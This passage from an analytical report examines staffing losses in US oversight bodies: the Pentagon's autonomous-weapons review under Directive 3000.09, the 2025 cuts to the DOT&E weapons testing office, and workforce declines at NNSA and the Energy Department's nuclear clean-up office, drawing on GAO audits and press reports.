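| Law | Preliminary legal review | Completed legal review |

The deputy secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or likely countermeasures later "substantially differ" from those in the original approval.

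Much of the difficulty comes from that last rule. A software update might make a drone slightly better at recognising the tanks it already attacks, or it might change which vehicles the drone treats as tanks. Reviewers have to decide which has happened, and the manufacturer's description may not settle it. They also have to judge whether a test was realistic and its results would hold against an enemy who adapts. They need knowledge of weapons engineering, machine learning and the law of war, and few people have all three.

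### Who carries out the review

Requests for review go to the director of the Emerging Capabilities Policy Office, which is part of the office of the under secretary for policy. An Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group supports the senior officials who conduct the review, and it can also advise the armed services on whether a weapon needs one. Its members come from ten parts of the department, including the lawyers, the Joint Staff and the weapons testing office. The testing office lost many of its staff in 2025. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that advocates and experts found the revised directive helpful because its flowchart and working group turned a vague process into a clear procedure. The revision lengthened the directive from 15 pages to 24.

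There appears to be no public figure for how many people work in the Emerging Capabilities Policy Office or how many of them handle the directive. The directive specifies which offices must send representatives to the working group but not how many specialists must support them. The group's members must be federal employees or active-duty service members, so OSD cannot fill seats with contractors, whom it has often used to get around its staff ceiling. According to a 2015 audit that Ortiz cites, contractors made up 3,287 of the almost 6,000 people in OSD.

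The public record is better on who led the drafting. Paul Scharre led the working group that wrote the 2012 directive, and had moved to the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, by the time he published a commentary on the 2023 revision (Scharre 2023). Michael Horowitz headed the Emerging Capabilities Policy Office when that revision came out, as Breaking Defense reported, and has since left government too. Such turnover is normal in Washington. Both men still write about the subject and their successors can consult them, but neither can see current classified programmes as part of his job. The July 2026 staff list shows one acting deputy assistant secretary covering both emerging capabilities and force development.

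The review also depends on the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office, which issues guidance on testing AI in these weapons and has a seat on the working group. The department established the office in 2021 as an equal of the research and information offices, according to *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank. DefenseScoop reported in *Pentagon’s AI office eliminates CTO directorate in pursuit of ‘efficiencies’* that the office later abolished its chief technology officer's directorate, which had received more than $340 million in fiscal 2024. An official said the change had "minimal mission impact" because every other directorate had its own technical staff.

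That is plausible, since specialists can be more useful beside the people they advise than in a central unit. But DefenseScoop also reports that many senior leaders and technical employees have left the office, and the official would not say where the directorate's people and duties had gone. The first chief technology officer had already returned to the MIT laboratory he came from. The department favours such streamlining more widely. Michael (2026), the under secretary for research and engineering, told Congress that it was replacing a "fragmented and siloed" set of innovation offices with a unified model. A single set of priorities may well speed up development, but reviewers need enough independence to disagree with the developers.

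### Yearly updates and more weapons to review

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the department to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. The order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), calls for AI systems that respect the chain of command and for removing unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment. The public record does not make clear whether the department met the deadline.

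The directive went more than ten years without a major revision, so reviewing it every year will add a lot of work for whoever does it. The order also gave defence and intelligence officials 90 or 120 days to produce other documents, including a policy on AI in national security systems, standard testing methods and a joint strategy for managing AI risks. Some of the same specialists will probably have to contribute to several of these.

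The order requires agencies to use special hiring and pay authorities to recruit AI specialists faster, and it requires OPM to start work on a reserve of outside experts who can help when needed. But the White House set no number of posts for either measure and made the whole order subject to available funds. Under the 2023 rules, reservists who are not federal employees could advise the working group but could not join it.

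Frequent revision could help with institutional memory, since a team that reworks the text every year will remember why each clause is there. After a decade without revision, everyone who knew may have left. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, told NOTUS in *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that a policy on this technology can be out of date within six months. Horowitz said in the same article that he was not especially worried about an update, because the 2023 text was meant to adapt to new technology and he trusted the armed forces to want reliable weapons.

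Others thought the deadline too short. Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to the defence secretary a week after the order to ask how the department would prevent friendly fire and harm to civilians. He also asked whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, the Pentagon's effort to mass-produce cheap drones, had any staff dedicated to civilian harm. He had received no answer when NOTUS spoke to him the following week. A department official told the outlet that under the directive a human operator had always been "in the loop". That phrase usually describes weapons whose targets a human has selected, but the directive also allows weapons that select their own targets. If officials blur this distinction in public, the department needs people readily available who know the directive well.

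Congress has also imposed reporting requirements on the department. According to the Congressional Research Service, the department must explain any change to the directive within 30 days, report every year until the end of 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, and notify Congress of any waiver. These requirements make the process easier to check from outside, but department staff have to write the reports.

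The number of weapons that need a review is likely to rise. In July 2026 the Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* set up one office to direct the development, purchase and fielding of unmanned and autonomous systems, except for the largest programmes. The office inherits one of the biggest spending increases in the Pentagon's budget, according to Federal Times. On 30 September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a four-star command for autonomous warfare, as Oliverio (2026) reported in *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*. Two months later an internal memo set near-term deadlines for setting up the command, according to Vincent (2026) in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

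Inside Unmanned Systems' *Pentagon Consolidates Unmanned Systems Under New Portfolio Manager* reports that the new purchasing office can hire directly, despite the department's hiring freezes and staff reductions, and can stop the fielding of any system that is not ready for production. The hiring exemption covers the staff who buy and field the weapons but not the policy staff who review them. The office's director reports to the deputy secretary, who can also waive the review. If more weapons arrive but the number of reviewers stays flat, the department will face pressure to approve weapons more slowly or grant more waivers, and Congress should at least be told about the waivers.

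## The Pentagon's weapons testing office after the 2025 cuts

The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) judges whether new weapons work in realistic conditions before the armed services buy them in large numbers. It also sits on the working group that supports reviews of autonomous weapons under Directive 3000.09. Congress created the office in 1983, after M16 rifles jammed in combat in Vietnam and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun failed tests. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilian posts. GAO audited the effects a year later, using staffing records and interviews with the specialists who stayed.

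### How the office follows a weapon through testing

The armed services run the weapons tests, and their testers answer to leaders who often want the weapon in the field quickly. The Pentagon's testing office checks their work from outside. Its director can go straight to the defence secretary, send observers to tests and see the data, according to PolicyRisk's summary of the law. The statute, *10 USC 139*, also entitles the director to enough professional staff, though it doesn't specify how many.

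An action officer is the person in the office who assesses a particular weapon programme. The work begins before any testing, when the programme's own team writes a test and evaluation master plan. This plan sets out each test's objectives, the measures of success, the schedule and the resources, according to the Defense Acquisition University's guide *Major Capability Acquisition (MCA)*. The officer must judge whether the planned tests would expose the weapon's likely faults. For example, a radio that works on a quiet range may fail when an enemy jams it, and tests without jamming would not reveal this. The office must approve the plan if the programme is on its oversight list.

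Operational tests come later and use weapons built to the final design in the production factory. The law bars the manufacturer from taking part. In live-fire tests, crews fire real ammunition to measure how much damage a weapon does or a vehicle can survive. The office confirms that the services carried out the planned tests, evaluates the results, and reports to the defence secretary and Congress on whether the weapon is fit for combat. Until Congress has that report, the department can build only a limited number, in many cases 10% of the total purchase, according to *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops* by the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), an advocacy group. The secretary can still go ahead with a weapon that did badly, as the department did with the F-35 fighter, but Congress will know about the faults.

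The Army's new XM7 rifle shows what kind of judgement this takes. The testing office found that the rifle, fitted with its electronic sight, had a low probability of getting through a 72-hour mission without a critical failure. Each soldier would also carry 140 rounds, compared with 210 for the current M4. Testers need to compare whole squads in realistic fights to find out whether the better sight and heavier ammunition make up for these drawbacks. In August 2025 the office dropped operational testing of the XM7 from its oversight list and kept only live-fire testing.

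Some older evidence suggests that the office's scrutiny improves tests. In *Test and Evaluation* (1997), GAO examined 13 weapon programmes and concluded that oversight had made realistic and thorough testing more likely. It attributed the office's effectiveness mainly to its independence, including its right to report directly to Congress. The 2025 cuts left that right in place but removed most of the office's staff.

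### The May 2025 memorandum

Hegseth explained the cuts in the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), a two-page memorandum dated 27 May. He wrote that an internal review had found redundant and non-essential functions not required by law, that these slowed the delivery of weapons to troops, and that the changes would save more than $300 million a year. The office was to keep 30 civilians, including at most one senior executive, and 15 military staff. Everyone else was to receive a layoff notice within seven days, and all existing senior executives went on leave at once. Contractor support also had to end within seven days, and the office had to wait 60 days before asking for any of it back.

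Before the cuts, the office had filled 106 of its 126 authorised civilian positions, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns*. A defence official gave a lower count of 82 civilians and 12 military staff in Military Times' *Hegseth cuts Pentagon’s testing office in half, appoints new leader* (2025). The two counts may treat people on loan from the armed services differently. The office lost 72% of its civilian staff by the first count and 63% by the second.

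Most of the $300 million in savings would have to come from contracts and other spending rather than salaries, because even at a generous $300,000 each, the 96 posts would cost less than $29 million a year. In an August 2026 letter, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both Democrats, were still asking for the analysis behind the figure (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026).

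Critics of the office have complained for years that its reviews go beyond what the law requires and hold up urgent programmes. Hegseth made the case for speed in November 2025, when he said, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." A weapon that arrives years late does put troops in danger, because they have to fight with the old one. But Responsible Statecraft's *Why would the Pentagon want to hide weapons testing results?* reports that independent assessments found no undue delay or expense from testing. Cutting the staff could also delay some weapons, since full production has to wait for a report that fewer people are now available to write.

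The office's plans to oversee tests of Golden Dome, the administration's planned missile defence system, may also have helped trigger the decision. *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump’s Pentagon* (Albon, 2025) cites anonymous sources for this claim, and the memorandum does not mention Golden Dome.

### What GAO counted

GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing*, published on 30 June 2026, is an audit of how the memorandum affected the office. Between January and June 2026, the auditors reviewed staffing data, interviewed officials from the testing office and the deputy secretary's office, and read documents from the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), the non-profit research centre that had supplied much of the office's contract support. An appendix lists the number of authorised civilian positions in each part of the office.

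| Part of the office | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

The May column adds up to 89, not 126. The table has no row for the directorate for strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies, which the office abolished. This may explain part of the difference.

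The number of weapon programmes on the oversight list also fell, from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025, according to GAO. It had been between 237 and 266 in each year from 2021 to 2024. Some of the programmes removed had finished testing, merged with other programmes or ceased to exist. The office decided that others no longer needed oversight. GAO's totals therefore do not show how many programmes the office would have kept with more staff.

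Even after the office shortened its list of programmes, it had more programmes per position than before the cuts. In January 2026 it had 3.8 per position, up from 2.1 if the starting point is 126 positions, or from 3.0 if it is 89. For some weeks in the summer of 2025, before the list was shortened, 30 positions covered about 250 programmes, more than eight each. These ratios are crude because some programmes take far more work than others and the positions include administrative staff. They also leave out the lost contractors, so they probably understate the increase in workload.

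GAO also found that stopping IDA's contract disrupted the office's access to the department's raw test data, which IDA managed. The disruption lasted about two months, roughly as long as the memorandum's 60-day bar on requests for contractor support. IDA's president told staff that the Pentagon had terminated all of the institute's tasks for the testing office, CBS News reported. Officers taking over programmes from colleagues who had just left therefore had to work without those colleagues or the data. GAO found that the office had also lost some of its secure workspace, the guarded rooms in which staff may read and discuss highly classified material. Even an officer with the right clearance and expertise may be unable to do the work without a place in one of these rooms.

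GAO's audit also concluded that the changes had streamlined some processes. The office restructured its oversight, creating a technical director position and a single area for space and strategic warfare. Simpler procedures could free up time for the remaining officers, but GAO judged that the office's capacity for oversight had fallen overall.

### What the action officers said

The evidence on expertise comes mostly from the action officers, who told GAO that they had received more programmes, programmes in unfamiliar fields, or both. The department had done little to plan for this, since the memorandum set the total number of posts but did not list the skills they should cover.

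The officers identified electronic warfare as a particular gap. Electronic warfare means jamming or deceiving an enemy's radar, radios and guidance systems, and resisting the enemy's attempts to do the same. It matters for aircraft, ships and missiles, so a table organised by air, sea and land does not show whether anyone in the office understands it. An air warfare specialist can probably learn to read a report on jamming fairly quickly, but would need much longer to learn to notice that the test used an outdated jammer.

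The officers also feared that weapons would reach troops with shortcomings that nobody had documented. GAO took this risk seriously but did not identify any fielded weapon with an undetected fault, as Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) notes. The officers have reason to stress the damage, because they lost colleagues and gained work. Their descriptions of their own assignments are still good evidence, because they know which programmes they cover and what they were trained in, and the staffing figures fit what they say. Their fear about faulty weapons is a prediction, and the lack of a known case after one year does little to refute it, because a fault that testers missed may not appear until troops use the weapon in combat.

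Officers also worried that the services might avoid operational and live-fire tests by using the "middle tier of acquisition", a faster route for prototyping and fielding weapons that skips some of the usual steps. In fiscal 2024 Congress gave the office $10.6 million to oversee more of these programmes, but by February 2026 only 15 of roughly 110 were on its oversight list. The law doesn't explicitly put them under the office's oversight, so an overloaded office can leave them out more easily than major programmes. GAO suggested that Congress consider whether to require oversight of them.

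Losing senior executives affected the office's standing with the services. The deputy directors had ranked roughly level with a two-star general, which helped them when they disagreed with the officers running a weapon programme. They also provided continuity when directors and administrations changed. The office replaced them with GS-15 action officers, who had no supervisory authority and took on the deputy role in addition to their existing jobs, leaving them less time for their own programmes. The current director told GAO that he was working to turn the deputy roles into senior supervisory posts, still at GS-15.

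### Partial restaffing and a hidden list

The office regained 15 authorised positions within months of the cut. It had 45 by September 2025, according to Military Times, and the same number in January 2026. The department was still dismissing people while the authorised number rose, issuing six rounds of layoff notices between June and October. A temporary funding law paused layoffs across the government in November.

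Cyber assessment got back to nine of its original ten positions, while land warfare had five of 19. This may be sensible if the department expects cyber and space weapons to need the most scrutiny, but it leaves very few people for tanks, artillery and rifles. The figures are for authorised positions, so they do not show how many of the dismissed specialists came back or whether new people filled the posts.

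The office's leadership has settled somewhat. In his memorandum, Hegseth replaced the acting director, Raymond O'Toole, with Carroll Quade, a Navy testing official who served temporarily. Amy Henninger now holds the post permanently, with a principal deputy, according to DOT&E's *Leadership*. The office has also kept producing its main public document. In DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), Quade wrote that the office had continued to provide timely, rigorous and independent evaluations. The report is dated March 2026, after the legal deadline of 31 January. The delay could have several causes and is only weak evidence that the office was short of staff.

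Congress has tried to protect the office's resources. Section 904 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 requires the secretary to request enough money for the director to carry out the office's legal duties and for research centres such as IDA to support the office. Responsible Statecraft reports that the administration nevertheless proposed cutting the office's budget by two-thirds for fiscal 2027. Congress also asked for a report, due 60 days after the 2026 spending law took effect, on how the reorganisation had affected testing. The office had not delivered it by May. In June, a year after the cuts, the office was still analysing its workforce and workload.

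The oversight list has become harder to follow from outside. POGO counted 152 programmes marked for operational testing in August 2025, down from 251 in May. POGO's August count is lower than GAO's 173 at least partly because some programmes, such as the XM7, remained on the list only for live-fire testing. In October, Warren and Norcross said the programmes removed included several space and missile defence efforts that could be linked to Golden Dome, according to Breaking Defense's *Lawmakers press Pentagon on cuts to oversight of key missile defense programs* (2025).

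A newer public list followed in May 2026. In July, DOT&E's *Publications* page also linked to a list that the office updated weekly, but only people with a military access card could open it. On 30 July the office removed the links to 25 years of annual reports. By mid-August, POGO found, the page linked only to the restricted list, although old reports still opened for anyone who knew their addresses. A defence official justified the removal by saying that adversaries could use AI to combine details from the reports into profiles of American weaknesses, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026).

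That concern is reasonable, since AI models are good at assembling scattered facts. But the law requires an unclassified version of the annual report that can be distributed without restriction, and the department could keep sensitive details in the classified version. Outsiders used the public reports and lists to see which programmes the office was watching and what it found. Without these documents, they will find it harder to tell whether the smaller staff is missing things.

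### The wider loss of Pentagon civilians

The testing office's cuts were a tiny part of a reduction across the Pentagon's civilian workforce. The department had more than 793,000 civilian employees in January 2025 and lost about 78,000 of them, or 10%, during the year, according to GAO's *Civilian Workforce* (2026). It had expected to lose 5 to 8%.

Hegseth set the size of the testing office and managers chose whom to keep, but most of the department shrank mainly through resignations and a hiring freeze. Outside the testing office, 46,229 people left through deferred resignation and 6,650 retired early. The department dismissed about 1,573 probationary employees, slightly fewer than in an average year. The hiring freeze contributed at least as much as the resignations. The Pentagon hired 33,781 civilians in 2025, about 59,500 fewer than usual. Some agencies obtained exemptions from the freeze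 for jobs such as physicians and contract auditors.

By law, the defence secretary must analyse the effects on seven things, including workload, readiness and lethality, before reducing planned civilian staffing. GAO looked at 14 parts of the department that had planned reductions for fiscal 2023 to 2025, before the large cuts. Eleven said they had done the analysis, but only the Missile Defense Agency could provide documents covering all seven. Officials told GAO that the requirement applied to the deferred resignations of 2025 but not to the hiring freeze or the dismissal of probationary staff. On that reading, the department could leave tens of thousands of posts empty without examining which skills it was losing.

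GAO also found that the department had no plan to learn from the 2025 reductions. Officials in some agencies reported better organisation and others described strained capacity, but nobody was responsible for collecting these experiences. The department accepted GAO's recommendation to make such a plan, and a Pentagon official told Noury, a Military Times reporter, that the department was evaluating the findings. GAO lists the recommendation as open. Such a plan could prevent some easily avoidable mistakes. For example, the department could have copied the test data to a government system before cancelling IDA's support, so that the remaining officers had it from the first day.

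## The US nuclear weapons and nuclear clean-up offices

The Energy Department went through the same resignations and hiring freeze as the Pentagon in 2025. Two of its offices oversee contractors who do dangerous nuclear work. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) covers nuclear weapons, and the Office of Environmental Management covers the clean-up of waste from earlier production. Both have fewer people than they needed according to their own studies.

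In May 2024 GAO reported that NNSA had about 1,800 federal employees and more than 55,000 contractor employees, or roughly 31 contractor employees for each federal one. NNSA's programme offices manage each weapon programme across the sites that contribute to it. Field offices, generally at the sites, manage the contracts locally and oversee security.

If this oversight weakens, the contractors still deliver components and progress reports, and problems may take years to appear. GAO cites a major NNSA project in which federal staff recognised cost and schedule problems too late, according to an independent analysis. NNSA eventually cancelled the project, partly because of these failings.

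The federal headcount alone can also be misleading. By early 2026 it was 1,755, only slightly below the 2024 figure, but GAO now put the contractor workforce at about 70,000. The number of contractor employees per federal employee had risen about 30%, to about 40. The contractor figures are rounded and may not cover exactly the same groups.

### The legal ceiling and the two staffing studies

For years Congress limited NNSA to 1,890 employees, a ceiling it lifted in fiscal 2023. People can easily come to judge whether an office is fully staffed by its ceiling. Under that limit, an agency with 1,890 employees has no vacancies on paper, however much its work has grown.

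NNSA estimated that it needed many more staff than it had. Government Executive (2024) reported that a 2018 study by NNSA and OPM called for about 320 more full-time staff, an increase of 20%. In 2020 NNSA's cost-estimating office put the shortage at 684. An internal review that year found that offices lacked the resources to oversee two weapon programmes.

GAO judged the methods of both studies sound, which makes their estimates more credible, even though agencies have a reason to overestimate the staff they need. The estimates differ by a factor of two, so we can be much more confident that there is a shortage than about how large it is.

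NNSA's budget requests eventually reached the staffing level in the 2018 study. But its planned requests through fiscal 2026 stayed about 200 posts below the level in the 2020 study, according to GAO, so NNSA was not asking Congress for all the people it thought it needed. Officials said this was partly because they had not fully built detailed workforce planning into the budget. They had developed a new planning process meant to fix this.

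### Recruitment and the reasons people left

NNSA lost staff at a higher rate than the federal government as a whole from fiscal 2013 to 2022. It competes for engineers and scientists with the Defense Department, the arms industry, other parts of the Energy Department and its own contractors. A federal engineer who knows a weapons site well is likely to be useful to the company that runs it, which is not bound by federal pay scales. A congressional commission reported in 2023 that many experienced staff had left NNSA for better-paid or more attractive industries. About 19% of the staff could retire that year, and NNSA expected this to reach 34% by fiscal 2028.

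The agency had responded by attending more recruiting events and paying incentives to new and existing staff. The 2024 audit found that the agency didn't regularly check whether these efforts worked. For example, it had not assessed which events produced the most candidates.

NNSA also used exit surveys to ask departing staff what they had liked and why they were leaving. GAO reviewed results from March 2021 to December 2022. NNSA had no continuing process for analysing such information and sharing it among its offices, so managers could easily end up offering bonuses to people who were leaving because of their workload.

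NNSA has acted on some of this. In June 2025 it finished a personnel platform that shows authorised, filled and vacant posts, and the next month it set up a working group on recruitment and retention. GAO closed one recommendation as a result. In February 2026 it kept another open because it was still waiting for evidence that NNSA regularly measured results. NNSA also built a tool to track how offices respond to the government's annual staff survey, but the government did not run the survey in fiscal 2025.

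### Repeated reorganisations

NNSA has changed its high-level structure many times since Congress created it in 1999. Many of the changes affected how directly the field offices reported to the administrator in Washington. The agency closed an intermediate layer of operations offices in December 2002, set up an infrastructure and operations office in June 2012, and changed the field offices' reporting line again in December 2014.

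Outside reviewers had pressed for reform, including a 2014 congressional panel that found dysfunctional relations between headquarters and the field, which it attributed partly to staff not understanding what each office was responsible for. In 2020 a joint panel of the National Academies and the National Academy of Public Administration found that management and coordination had improved, but it wanted more progress. This is some evidence that the changes helped, or at least that they did not prevent improvement.

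For its 2023 report, GAO interviewed officials from 19 NNSA offices, who credited the agency's structure at the time with benefits such as more effective mission performance. Removing one management layer plausibly made it easier for field specialists' warnings to reach the top. But the officials were assessing their own agency, and GAO gives no measure of performance before and after each change.

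In July 2022, five months after the interviews ended, NNSA began to reorganise again, changing its offices for contract and project management and for infrastructure. Its policy required anyone proposing such a change to analyse whether it was the most efficient way to meet the agency's goals, but did not require a check that data supported the conclusion. In February 2025 GAO found that NNSA's next reform effort, the Enhanced Mission Delivery Initiative, had not fully followed GAO's key practices either. GAO had recommended that NNSA assess how its reforms would affect the workforce, and that recommendation was still open in March 2026, according to FedScoop's *Nuclear agency’s top IT official says AI gains will lead to workforce*.

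### The dismissals of February 2025

On 11 February 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to prepare large-scale layoffs. *NNSA Workers Fired, Rehired* (Flatoff, 2025) reported that the administration dismissed some 300 NNSA employees two days later. That would be about 15% of NNSA's federal staff.

An Energy Department spokesman disputed the number, telling CNN that fewer than 50 people had lost their jobs and that they mainly did administrative and clerical work. CNN's sources said the dismissed staff included people who inspected weapons and oversaw contractors at the production sites, as well as headquarters staff who wrote the contractors' requirements. Antena 3's *Oamenii lui Trump au concediat sute de angajați*, a Romanian report of CNN's story, includes both accounts.

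The dismissals applied to probationary employees, and one of CNN's sources said only the office that transports nuclear weapons was exempt. Managers therefore removed many of the people NNSA had just recruited to reduce its staff shortage, without regard to how well they performed or whether their jobs were needed.

NNSA began withdrawing the dismissals the next morning. Teresa Robbins, the acting administrator, told staff that she had instructions to do so. She said that probationary employees who still had their jobs were safe and that people who had lost access to the agency's computer systems would get it back.

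Most of the dismissals evidently did not last. Bureaucracy Times' *The National Security Exemption Was Good for Thirty-Five Hires* (2026), a blog post based on the full text of GAO's latest audit, reports that only 45 of NNSA's 669 departures since fiscal 2023 were involuntary. Withdrawn dismissals do not count as departures, so this figure does not show how many people received dismissal notices. The dismissals nevertheless explain little of the fall in staff that followed, unless they led people to resign later, which NNSA's departure figures cannot show.

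### From 1,991 staff to 1,755

GAO released its audit of the reductions on 16 October 2026. NNSA had committed in 2024 to rebuilding its workforce. It hired 95 people in the third quarter of fiscal 2024, and its headcount peaked at 1,991 in October to December 2024. By January to March 2026 it had fallen to 1,755, a loss of 236 people or 11.9%, according to Defense Daily's report on the audit. That more than reversed the gains since fiscal 2023.

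Meanwhile, NNSA's workload was the largest since the Cold War. The agency has a $25 billion annual budget and is overseeing a $200 billion, two-decade plan to modernise nuclear weapons and the buildings where contractors make them. GAO found that presidential directives in early 2025 had led NNSA to limit hiring and stop its workforce planning, which identified the skills it needed. The agency began to lose those skills at about the same time.

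In calendar year 2025, NNSA hired 35 people, including only two in one quarter, and lost 256. Its net loss was about 11% of its staff, almost the same as at the 22 large agencies for which GAO had full data. A smaller share of NNSA's staff left, about 13% compared with 17.6% at those agencies, but it hired only one person for every seven who left, compared with about one for every three elsewhere.

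This is surprising because the hiring freeze exempted national security posts. A separate executive order told agencies to hire no more than one person for every four who left. Bureaucracy Times points out that even this limit would have let NNSA hire 64 people, though GAO's report does not establish whether the limit applied to posts exempt from the freeze. A lack of salary money does not seem to have been the main obstacle either, since the account that funds most federal salaries had grown from $475 million to $525 million.

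The deferred resignation programme also excluded national security positions, yet 112 NNSA employees left through it, 84 by retiring and 28 by resigning. Officials told GAO that they had found several applicants ineligible, but the report does not give the criteria they used. NNSA did not lay anyone off through a formal reduction in force.

The number of staff in mission-critical occupations, the job categories that NNSA considers essential, fell from 983 to 849, or 13.6%, while the rest of the workforce fell by about 10%. Specialist capacity therefore shrank somewhat faster than total headcount, even before accounting for experience.

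Some offices lost far more than the average. The environment, safety and health office went from 79 people to 60. The Nevada field office lost about 21% of its staff, the one at Los Alamos in New Mexico about 18%, and the one at the Y-12 plant in Tennessee about 15%. One field office, which GAO did not name, lost about 40% of the staff who oversee security.

NNSA officials told GAO that they had cut back some oversight, including of the security of nuclear materials. Newhouse (2026) led with this finding in *Oversight of nuclear material security cut back due to civil service reductions*. The finding is evidence that NNSA did less checking, but it doesn't show that any material went missing. Still, the admission comes from NNSA itself, which has little reason to exaggerate a weakness in nuclear security.

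### NNSA's plans to recover

The officials said they hoped to make up for the losses with technology, including AI. James Wolff, NNSA's chief information officer, said in March 2026 that AI would probably let the agency use fewer people, according to FedScoop. NNSA already uses AI to match data between systems and to support emergency operations. AI could probably also do much of the work of comparing contractors' reports and finding inconsistencies.

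Officials told GAO that limited staff expertise and restrictions on classified systems constrained their use of AI. People also have to decide which discrepancies matter and, for physical security, check in person. The agency has been losing some of the staff best able to do this.

In April 2026 NNSA's administrator, Brandon Williams, told Congress that the agency planned to hire about 100 federal employees, as Salem (2026), in *NNSA Williams: plan to hire 100 federal employees across enterprise*, reported. Even if nobody else left, that would replace fewer than half of the 236. It would bring the headcount to about 1,855, still more than 500 below the 2,369 full-time equivalents that one of NNSA's studies, evidently the 2020 one, set as the right level for fiscal 2026. (Headcount and full-time equivalents are slightly different measures, so this gap is approximate.)

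The work is likely to keep growing. For fiscal 2027 the administration requested 29% more for NNSA as a whole and 10% more for federal salaries and expenses, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues*. But the 2026 total behind the 29% figure leaves out $3.9 billion for weapons that Congress provided in a separate law. With that money included, the increase is about 12%, much closer to the increase for federal staff.

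NNSA also had to send about 1,400 employees home without pay in October 2025, after Congress failed to agree on government funding. About 400 stayed at work to protect life and property. Nuclear Newswire's *NNSA furloughs 1,400 employees, pays contractors until end of month* reports that this was the first furlough in the agency's history and that contractors were still working. During that period, contractor employees outnumbered federal staff on duty by well over 100 to one. A short furlough does not directly damage expertise, but it may well give people with other job offers a reason to leave.

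### The clean-up office's losses

The Office of Environmental Management was severely short of staff before 2025. It oversees contractors who treat radioactive waste, take apart contaminated buildings and clean soil and groundwater at 15 sites. GAO's *Nuclear Waste Cleanup* (2024) reported 263 vacant posts at the end of fiscal 2023, and Government Executive's *Nuclear waste cleanup agency undermined by staff shortages, report says* (2024) reported attrition of 10.6% that year.

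That audit concluded that understaffing and poor workforce management had caused delays, cost overruns and workplace accidents at a time when the vacancy rate was only 17%. The evidence, which came from the Energy Department's own assessments, does not separate the effects of understaffing from those of poor management, but it links staffing to actual harm more directly than anything GAO found at NNSA.

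GAO's *Nuclear Waste Cleanup* (2026) found that the office's staff fell 33%, from 1,272 at the end of fiscal 2023 to 856 two years later. In fiscal 2025 alone, 409 people left, 312 of them through deferred resignation. Of those who left, 180 worked in mission-critical occupations, which include the three groups below.

| Occupation | Staff at end of fiscal 2025 | Left during the year | Vacancies | Vacancy rate | Can retire by 2030 |
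|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General engineering | 174 | 69 | 179 | 51% | 54 |
| Nuclear engineering | 19 | 14 | 23 | 55% | 8 |
| General physical science | 117 | 55 | 51 | 30% | 41 |

Nuclear engineering has the fewest people of the three and is probably the most fragile. The office has 19 nuclear engineers for 15 sites, and eight of them will be able to retire by 2030. Losing two or three more could leave a site without one.

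The office has also lost many of its experienced staff. In 2023, 44% of its staff, or about 560 people, were due to become eligible for retirement by 2030. Among the staff who remained in 2025, the share was 35%, or about 300 people. The share fell mainly because so many older employees had already left. According to Government Executive's *Nuclear waste oversight at risk as staffing vacancies mount, watchdog warns*, officials said the office was not hiring at entry level and "was losing knowledge at a rapid rate".

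Facility representatives check safety and compliance in person at the sites. Government Executive reported that 44% of these posts were vacant. The Carlsbad field office in New Mexico had no facility representatives left, and Los Alamos had one.

In December 2025 officials told GAO that 59 vacant posts were especially important to safety. They worried that heavy workloads might burn out the remaining staff and make operations less safe. No site had stopped work because of a vacancy, but this is weak reassurance, since part of a facility representative's job is to notice when work should stop.

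The Energy Department rejected the warning. A spokesperson told Government Executive that the office "remains fully equipped with the expertise necessary" for its critical projects. The statement did not address the 59 posts or explain how 19 nuclear engineers could do work that the office had said required 42.

### What the percentages count

GAO put the office's overall vacancy rate at 45%, based on a need for 1,515 full-time employees that the office identified in fiscal 2023. Subtracting 856 from 1,515 leaves 659, or 43.5% of that need, which is slightly below GAO's figure.

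The difference probably comes from how GAO counts vacancies. Each rate in the table above equals vacancies divided by the sum of vacancies and current staff. For general engineers, 179 ÷ (174 + 179) is 51%. This formula gives 45% for the whole office if there are about 700 vacancies, and E&E News' *Congressional watchdog raises alarm over staff shortage* reports a shortage of nearly 700. The formula also reproduces the 17% for fiscal 2023, from 263 vacancies and 1,272 staff.

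The vacancy count can exceed the gap in total headcount if some employees hold jobs that were not part of the 2023 estimate, or if some units have more people than it called for. For example, an extra budget analyst at headquarters reduces the headcount gap but does not fill an engineer's post in New Mexico. The vacancy count is therefore the better indicator of missing expertise, although it still depends on a three-year-old estimate of need.

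The federal staff at Hanford, a former plutonium production site in Washington State, fell from 305 to 209 in fiscal 2025, a loss of 96 people, 73 of them through deferred resignation. Cary's *Safety issues raised after WA nuclear site lost 37% of fed staff* reports a 37% loss, but 96 is only 31% of 305. It is 37% of 257, the average of the opening and closing headcounts, which is commonly used to calculate attrition rates. The 37% figure therefore appears to be an attrition rate, while the workforce shrank by 31%. Hanford's vacancy rate was 46%, with 175 posts open and 209 filled.

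### Hanford's project directors

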